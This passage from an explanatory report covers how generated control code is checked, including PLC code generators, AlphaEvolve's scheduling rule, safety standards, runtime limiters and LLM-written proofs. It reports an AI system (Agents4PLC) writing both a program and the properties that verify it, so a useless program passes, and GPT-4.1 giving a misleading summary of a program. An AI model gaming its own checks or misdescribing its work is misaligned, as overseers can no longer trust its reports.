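A comment has no effect on a program's score, so a search can keep a wrong one indefinitely. The steel-rolling controller had a "conservative" branch that never ran, and tuning left design 340 with a "weak band" whose lower edge was above its upper edge. Some of the coding agent's cache rules store the current time in a field called `next_access_vtime`, so a reader who trusted the name would think the rule uses the time of the next request.

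People also misdescribe code. One of the published cache rules adds a term called `ghost_bonus` to the score of an object that the cache has recently evicted and then taken back. A higher score makes the cache keep the object, so the name in the generated code is right, but Dwivedula and colleagues wrongly describe the term as a penalty in their text.

Language models can also explain a finished program, which at least separates the explanation from the search. *Scheduling That Speaks* gave GPT-4.1 the scheduling program and the definitions of its inputs. According to GPT-4.1's summary, the program favours the job with the most work remaining when many operations are available and "resources are balanced".

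If "resources" means the machines, the summary reverses the relationship. $LD$ rises as the machines' loads become more uneven, and its coefficient in $s_1$ is +0.79, so uneven loads favour this rule. The mistake is easy to make because the paper calls $LD$ "machine load balance".

The paper proposes a check for explanations like this one but reports no results from it. An explanation would have to mention only concepts that occur in the program and match the sign of each coefficient. This would catch invented reasons and many reversed ones. It could still miss the error about the machines, because a positive coefficient on something called "balance" seems to agree with the summary. To catch this error, the check would have to use the formula for $LD$ and ignore the name.

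A summary can also give the correct signs of the coefficients but mislead readers about which terms matter. GPT-4.1's summary lists the coefficient of +1.20 on available operations as a strong positive influence. With 15 jobs on 15 machines, $AO$ starts at 0.067, so this term adds only 0.08 to $s_1$. If the remaining operations take between 1 and 99 minutes, $ST$ is 0.99 and its term subtracts 1.82. With these values, $s_1$ can be positive only if the machines' loads are extremely uneven, almost no machine is free and the jobs have almost the same time remaining. The summary lists the most-work rule first, as the program does, but the program would hardly ever use it at this stage.

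In a stronger check, someone given only the explanation would predict which rule the program chooses in various states, and a computer would compare these predictions with the program's actual choices. Bashir and colleagues automate much the same test by having one language model rebuild a program from another model's explanation. The states should come from real schedules, because states made from random numbers between 0 and 1 would include many that never arise in a workshop.

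## How is generated control code checked before it runs on real equipment?

Most of the controllers described so far have run only in simulators. One exception is a generated rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The AlphaEvolve system found it, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) printed it in full in their paper, *AlphaEvolve*.

### A scheduling rule and a circuit

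If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no further job fits and the processors go to waste. The rule tries to prevent this. For each machine with room for a job, it calculates the share of the free processors that the job would take, $c$, and the share of the free memory, $m$:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Borg, the software that manages Google's clusters, favours the machine with the highest score. For a job that needs 4 processors and 8 GB of memory, three machines would score as follows:

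| Free on the machine | $c$ | $m$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 5 processors, 80 GB | 0.8 | 0.1 | −9.0 |
| 40 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule strongly favors machines where the job uses both resources evenly. On the machine with 5 free processors, the job would leave 72 GB of memory and only one processor to use it. Between two evenly matched machines, the rule picks the emptier one, so a reader who expected it to fill nearly full machines first would be wrong.

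The values $c$ and $m$ measure what the job takes, but the code calls them "residuals", which suggests what is left over. The rule would also divide by zero if a job requested no processors or no memory. The surrounding software determines whether such a job can reach the rule.

Google's checks relied mainly on measurement. The evaluator simulated the data centres from historical snapshots of jobs and machines. Engineers then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, rolled it out to all of Google's clusters and measured again. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Novikov and colleagues write that they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for this comparison.

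A bad choice of machine also does limited harm, because Borg first decides which machines can run a job, and the rule only ranks those machines. A poor rule would waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it.

AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPUs, the company's AI chips, removing bits that the circuit did not need. For example, the sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 510, which fits into 9 bits, so a circuit that reserves 12 bits for it wastes three. TPU designers confirmed that the change was correct. Software used later in the design process found the same saving independently.

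These designers had the old circuit as an exact specification, so they could compare the new design with it without knowing why AlphaEvolve had proposed the change. Novikov and colleagues used the same approach for a piece of low-level code that language models run on. They compared each new version with the original on random inputs during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final version, which ran 32% faster, was correct for all possible inputs. An engineer can't check an improved controller this way, because it has to behave differently from the old one to be an improvement.

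By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In it, the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of chips. Engineers can accept a counterintuitive circuit if they can show that it computes the right function. The report does not explain how they checked this one, and it gives no update on the scheduling rule.

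### From a requirement to a factory program

In factories, control code usually runs on a programmable logic controller, or PLC, which repeats a short cycle of reading its sensors, running its program and setting its outputs. The IEC 61131-3 standard defines the languages for PLCs, including Structured Text, which resembles Pascal. Manufacturers have their own dialects of these languages, so a program written for one brand may not compile on another.

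LLM4PLC, from 2024, was an early system for generating control programs. According to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a person guides the process while a language model turns a written requirement into Structured Text. Errors found by a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker are sent back to the language model. The model checker searches a model of the program for reachable states that violate a stated property. With these checks, the share of programs that passed rose from 47% to 72%.

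A small example shows what each stage can catch. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, describe a program that closes a gripper on a workpiece, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. Reduced to its essentials, it might look like this:

```
CloseGripper := Start;
Wait(IN := Start, PT := T#500ms);
RaiseLift := Wait.Q;
```

`Wait` is a timer whose output, `Wait.Q`, turns on once `Start` has been on for 500 milliseconds. The compiler would reject the program if the timer's declaration were missing. A model checker could prove that the lift never rises unless the gripper has received the command to close, because `Wait.Q` is on only while `Start` is on. The program passes both checks, but if the gripper takes 700 milliseconds to grasp the workpiece, the lift rises without it.

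An engineer who knows the gripper would probably want a sensor in place of the timer:

```
RaiseLift := Start AND PartHeld;
```

Now the lift waits for the workpiece. If the sensor fails, the lift waits forever, so the engineer also needs to decide how long the program may wait before raising an alarm.

In 2025, Yang, Wu and colleagues presented a more automated system in *AutoPLC*. It plans the program in words, looks up similar programs and the manufacturer's own functions, writes the code and sends it to the manufacturer's compiler. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then gets up to three rounds to fix any errors. Yang and colleagues tested the system on 914 tasks from three collections:

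| Collection | Tasks | Compiled, language model alone | Compiled, AutoPLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAT, an open-source library | 718 | 57.7% | 92.9% |
| Siemens function library | 151 | 15.2% | 92.7% |
| Siemens programming competition | 45 | 26.7% | 91.1% |

Producing a program took 52 seconds and cost 13 cents on average. Much of the improvement came from the similar programs used as examples. Without them, only 60% of the programs for the Siemens library compiled. The examples came from the same collections as the tasks. Yang and colleagues excluded those with overlapping names, but some with similar logic may have remained. A factory with unusual equipment might see a lower success rate.

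Compiling is a weak test of whether a program works. Yang and colleagues also ran generated programs for 71 tasks, using only tests that the human-written solution had passed. AutoPLC's programs all compiled, but they passed every test on just 35 of the tasks.

Yang and colleagues also reran LLM4PLC without the human guidance on 23 small control tasks, and under 5% of its programs passed formal verification. The open-source compiler sometimes rejected correct code, and the language model, GPT-4o, had trouble writing valid models and properties for the model checker. AutoPLC reached 78% on the same tasks, using properties supplied with the benchmark. LLM4PLC's weak results suggest that the original system relied on a person for some of the hardest work.

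### What the engineers thought of the code

Yang and colleagues then asked five experts to assess generated programs alongside their requirements. Three were automation engineers with 8, 7 and 2.5 years of PLC experience, and two were doctoral students who had each programmed in Structured Text for three years. The five experts made 65 assessments, 41 of them for programs that had compiled. On a five-point scale, those 41 assessments averaged 4.18 for correctness, 4.28 for following industry conventions, 4.19 for ease of modification and 4.53 for safety. The experts also rated the programs that had failed to compile as useful starting points.

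According to the experts' comments, only one of the 41 programs could not meet its requirement. That is hard to reconcile with the tests, in which half of the programs failed at least once. The samples were different, and some tests may have used inputs that an expert would consider unimportant, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that running the code easily reveals some errors that are easy to miss when reading it. The study had no human-written programs for comparison, so the experts might have rated an ordinary colleague's code similarly.

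The experts' specific objections are more informative than the averages. One expert wanted a program to reject a frequency of zero or below, because such a value could cause an error while the plant is running. Another objected to a motor's interlock, the logic that keeps it from receiving forward and reverse commands at the same time. The program determined the motor's direction from the state of the buttons, but the relay that switches the motor responds with a delay. The program is logically consistent, so a reviewer has to know about relays to see the problem.

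### Testing with the plant in the loop

Kim and colleagues connected generated PLC programs to simulated equipment, so that each command affected the next sensor readings. They wrote 100 tasks based on relationships they had found in industrial projects, and ran each program under several conditions, such as a slower gripper or a different starting position, for a total of 473 cases. GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's best model, completed 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Of the cases whose programs had passed a basic check of format and connections, 37% ended in a failed task or a safety violation.

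Systems with built-in verification did not reliably do better than the model alone. Using GPT-5.5, an adapted version of AutoPLC completed 38 of the 122 hard material-handling cases, while the model alone completed 35. On the 48 hard motion-control cases, AutoPLC completed 6 and the model alone completed 11. Several cases share each program, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

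Agents4PLC generates both control programs and the properties used to verify them, and one of its programs passed its checks but was useless. The program was meant to hand a workpiece to a receiver. It held the workpiece until the receiver confirmed its arrival, but the receiver could confirm this only after the gripper let go, so both waited indefinitely. The program passed because the property also required confirmation before release, a requirement that came from the same misunderstanding of the sensor as the code.

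*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) gives earlier verification rates for Agents4PLC of 68% on easy tasks and 42.3% on medium ones. A program counts as verified if it meets its specified properties, so it could pass without moving the workpiece if none of those properties require it to.

Kim and colleagues' simulator omits contact forces and bending, and they have not compared it with measurements from real machines. Experts wrote the benchmark's tasks, but a review by four practitioners still led to changes in 18 task descriptions, nearly a fifth of the total.

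### What safety standards require

Engineers can compare a PLC program generated from a requirement with that requirement. When a search selects controllers by their score, however, the score may be the only statement of what they are supposed to do. Having no other requirement to check against would undermine much of a formal review under two widely used safety standards. DO-178C (2011) covers aircraft software, and IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) covers electronic safety systems in industry. Both require more evidence as the possible harm increases.

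Standards such as DO-178C predate language models that write useful code, but they don't stop engineers from using one. DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool, or show that it can be trusted, if the tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output. A language model that drafts code needs no qualification as long as engineers verify the draft as fully as they would any other code, but an automated checker that replaces part of that verification does. The steel-rolling audit shows why, since it at first reported false proofs for dozens of controllers.

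DO-178C also requires developers to trace code to requirements. They divide the system's requirements into more detailed ones and show which of these each part of the code implements. Bosio and Mueller's first ball-in-cup program raises the cup when the ball moves to the right faster than 0.5 metres per second. An engineer could write this down as a requirement, but the code would meet it only because the requirement was copied from the code. DO-178C calls a detailed requirement that doesn't come from a higher-level one a derived requirement. Developers have to explain why it exists and pass it to the people assessing the system's safety. Most of the thresholds in a searched controller would be derived requirements, and developers could give little explanation for them beyond a good score.

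The pendulum program is easier to trace because an engineer can analyse the plant. Its tilt gain serves a real requirement, that the pendulum stay upright after a small push, and the engineer can calculate how large the gain has to be to meet it.

The rules on structural coverage are easier to satisfy, at least on paper. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them and look for code that the tests never reached. For the most critical aircraft software, they must also show that each condition can change a decision by itself. IEC 61508 highly recommends the same measure at its highest safety level. The ball-in-cup program moves the cup to the right if

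$$x_{\mathrm{cup}} < 0.2 \quad\text{or}\quad z_{\mathrm{cup}} < 0.2.$$

Three tests are enough for this decision. In one, the cup is near the top right corner and neither condition is true. The other two make one condition true at a time. A simulator can produce all three states within seconds.

Each test also needs an expected result. The requirements are supposed to provide it, but they don't specify where the cup should go when it is far to the right but low. The engineer can copy the answer from the program, which tests nothing, or check whether the ball eventually lands in the cup, which is weak evidence about this particular decision.

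Coverage analysis is good at exposing dead code. No test can reach the "conservative" branch of the best steel-rolling controller, and no test can make the checks against negative thresholds in the later ball-in-cup program evaluate to false. DO-178C requires developers to remove dead code and work out what they need to verify again. They can meet this requirement for a controller found by search with moderate effort.

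Code that runs but has no clear purpose is more troublesome. The relief terms in the simulated swimmer's controller change its commands, but removing them one at a time barely changed the swimmer's arrival time. A reviewer would want either a requirement that explains these terms or a version without them, but the published experiments are too narrow to justify either.

Both standards also call for independent review. DO-178C requires someone other than the author to carry out the most important checks on critical software. IEC 61508 requires an independent person to assess the least critical safety systems and an independent organisation to assess the most critical. With generated code, it is less obvious who counts as the author. If one language model writes the program, the properties it is checked against and the review, separate conversations do little to stop the model from misreading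 a sensor the same way each time, as in the Agents4PLC example. The engineer who designed the reward isn't fully independent either, since they may overlook in review a hazard they left out of the reward.

More recent guidance deals mainly with other uses of AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses AI inside safety functions, AI as a tool for developing them, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia and several other countries published principles for using AI in industrial control systems, emphasizing human oversight and fail-safe design. Neither document gives a procedure for tracing code that a search selected for its score.

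### Limiting a controller that nobody fully understands

Engineers can protect equipment without understanding the generated controller by putting a small, conventional program between the controller and the machine. This program lets a command through only if the machine will still be able to reach a safe state afterwards. Otherwise, a simple backup controller takes over. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s. Only the checking program and the backup need a thorough review, and both can be much simpler than the generated controller.

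Consider a motorised carriage moving towards the end of its track. It is at distance $d$ from the end, its speed is $v$, and the controller sends a command every $\Delta t$ seconds. The motor can accelerate it by at most $a$, and the brake can slow it by $b$. The limiter passes a command only if

$$v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta t^2 + \frac{(v + a\,\Delta t)^2}{2b} \le d.$$

The first two terms are the furthest the carriage can travel before the next command, and the third is its braking distance after that. If the condition holds, the carriage can still stop in time even if the generated controller accelerates as hard as possible for one more step. If it doesn't hold, the limiter brakes, and the check at the previous step has already ensured that there is enough room to stop. This argument covers any generated controller because it doesn't depend on how the controller computes its commands.

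With $v = 1$ metre per second, $a = b = 2$ metres per second squared and $\Delta t = 0.05$ seconds, the left side is 0.355 metres. Suppose the brake has worn and can now slow the carriage at only 1.5 metres per second squared. The limiter still applies its rule correctly, but with the outdated value of $b$. In the worst case, it allows one more acceleration command when the carriage is exactly 0.355 metres from the end. The carriage speeds up to 1.1 metres per second and hits the end at 0.55 metres per second.

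A limiter also needs a safe state it can reach. Stopping is an option for a carriage but not for an aircraft in flight. Under the earlier assumptions, the pendulum's motor can't hold it still beyond a lean of about 12 degrees, so a limiter that waits until 20 degrees would take over too late. If the limiter reads the same faulty sensor as the generated controller, it may not take over at all.

The limiter doesn't prevent hazards outside the formula. For example, a load hanging from the carriage could swing into someone while the carriage is far from the end of the track. The limiter also doesn't correct a controller that never moves the carriage, which is the same gap that let the steel-rolling controller stall.

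Controllers found by search raise a further difficulty because they often operate close to a limit. The first ball-in-cup program pushes the cup against the edge of its box much of the time. A limiter that kept the cup away from the edge would constantly interrupt the program, and the two together might catch far fewer balls than the program did when it was scored alone. Engineers can avoid this by including the limiter in the simulator during the search, as the steel-rolling search did with its action mask. Dwivedula and colleagues' restricted interfaces limit what generated code can do in a similar way.

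### Cheaper proofs

The limiter's argument is short enough to prove by hand. Proofs for larger programs used to take experts years, but language models have started to change that. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs that Claude, the company's AI model, had written with the verification company Theorem. The proofs cover 123 open-source software libraries.

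These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of the test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer marked as always true). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the result covers every input under 64 megabytes, for single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V processor with modelled Linux behaviour. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also fixed bugs it found along the way.

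A separate program, Rocq, checks every proof, so people don't need to trust Claude's reasoning. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs a good task for language models, because if a model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He would rather have AI-generated code proved correct than have a person review it.

"Correct" takes more work to define for a controller. The requirement not to crash is much the same for an image decoder and a text parser, but a proof that the pendulum program never crashes would hold whether it pushed the pendulum towards upright or away from it. The engineer also has to state what the pendulum should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs take less effort. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells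 verification services, but other evidence supports their claim. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark for verified programs and found that 80 of its 161 entries had arguably wrong specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

A proof about a controller also needs measurements of the equipment it controls. Under the same assumptions about the motor and weight, a computer can prove that the pendulum program is stable near upright with a 0.50-metre rod, but a proof for all rods from 0.49 to 0.51 metres would fail because the program's stability margin is too small. The range to check depends on how accurately the workshop cuts its rods, which the engineer has to find out and include in the specification.
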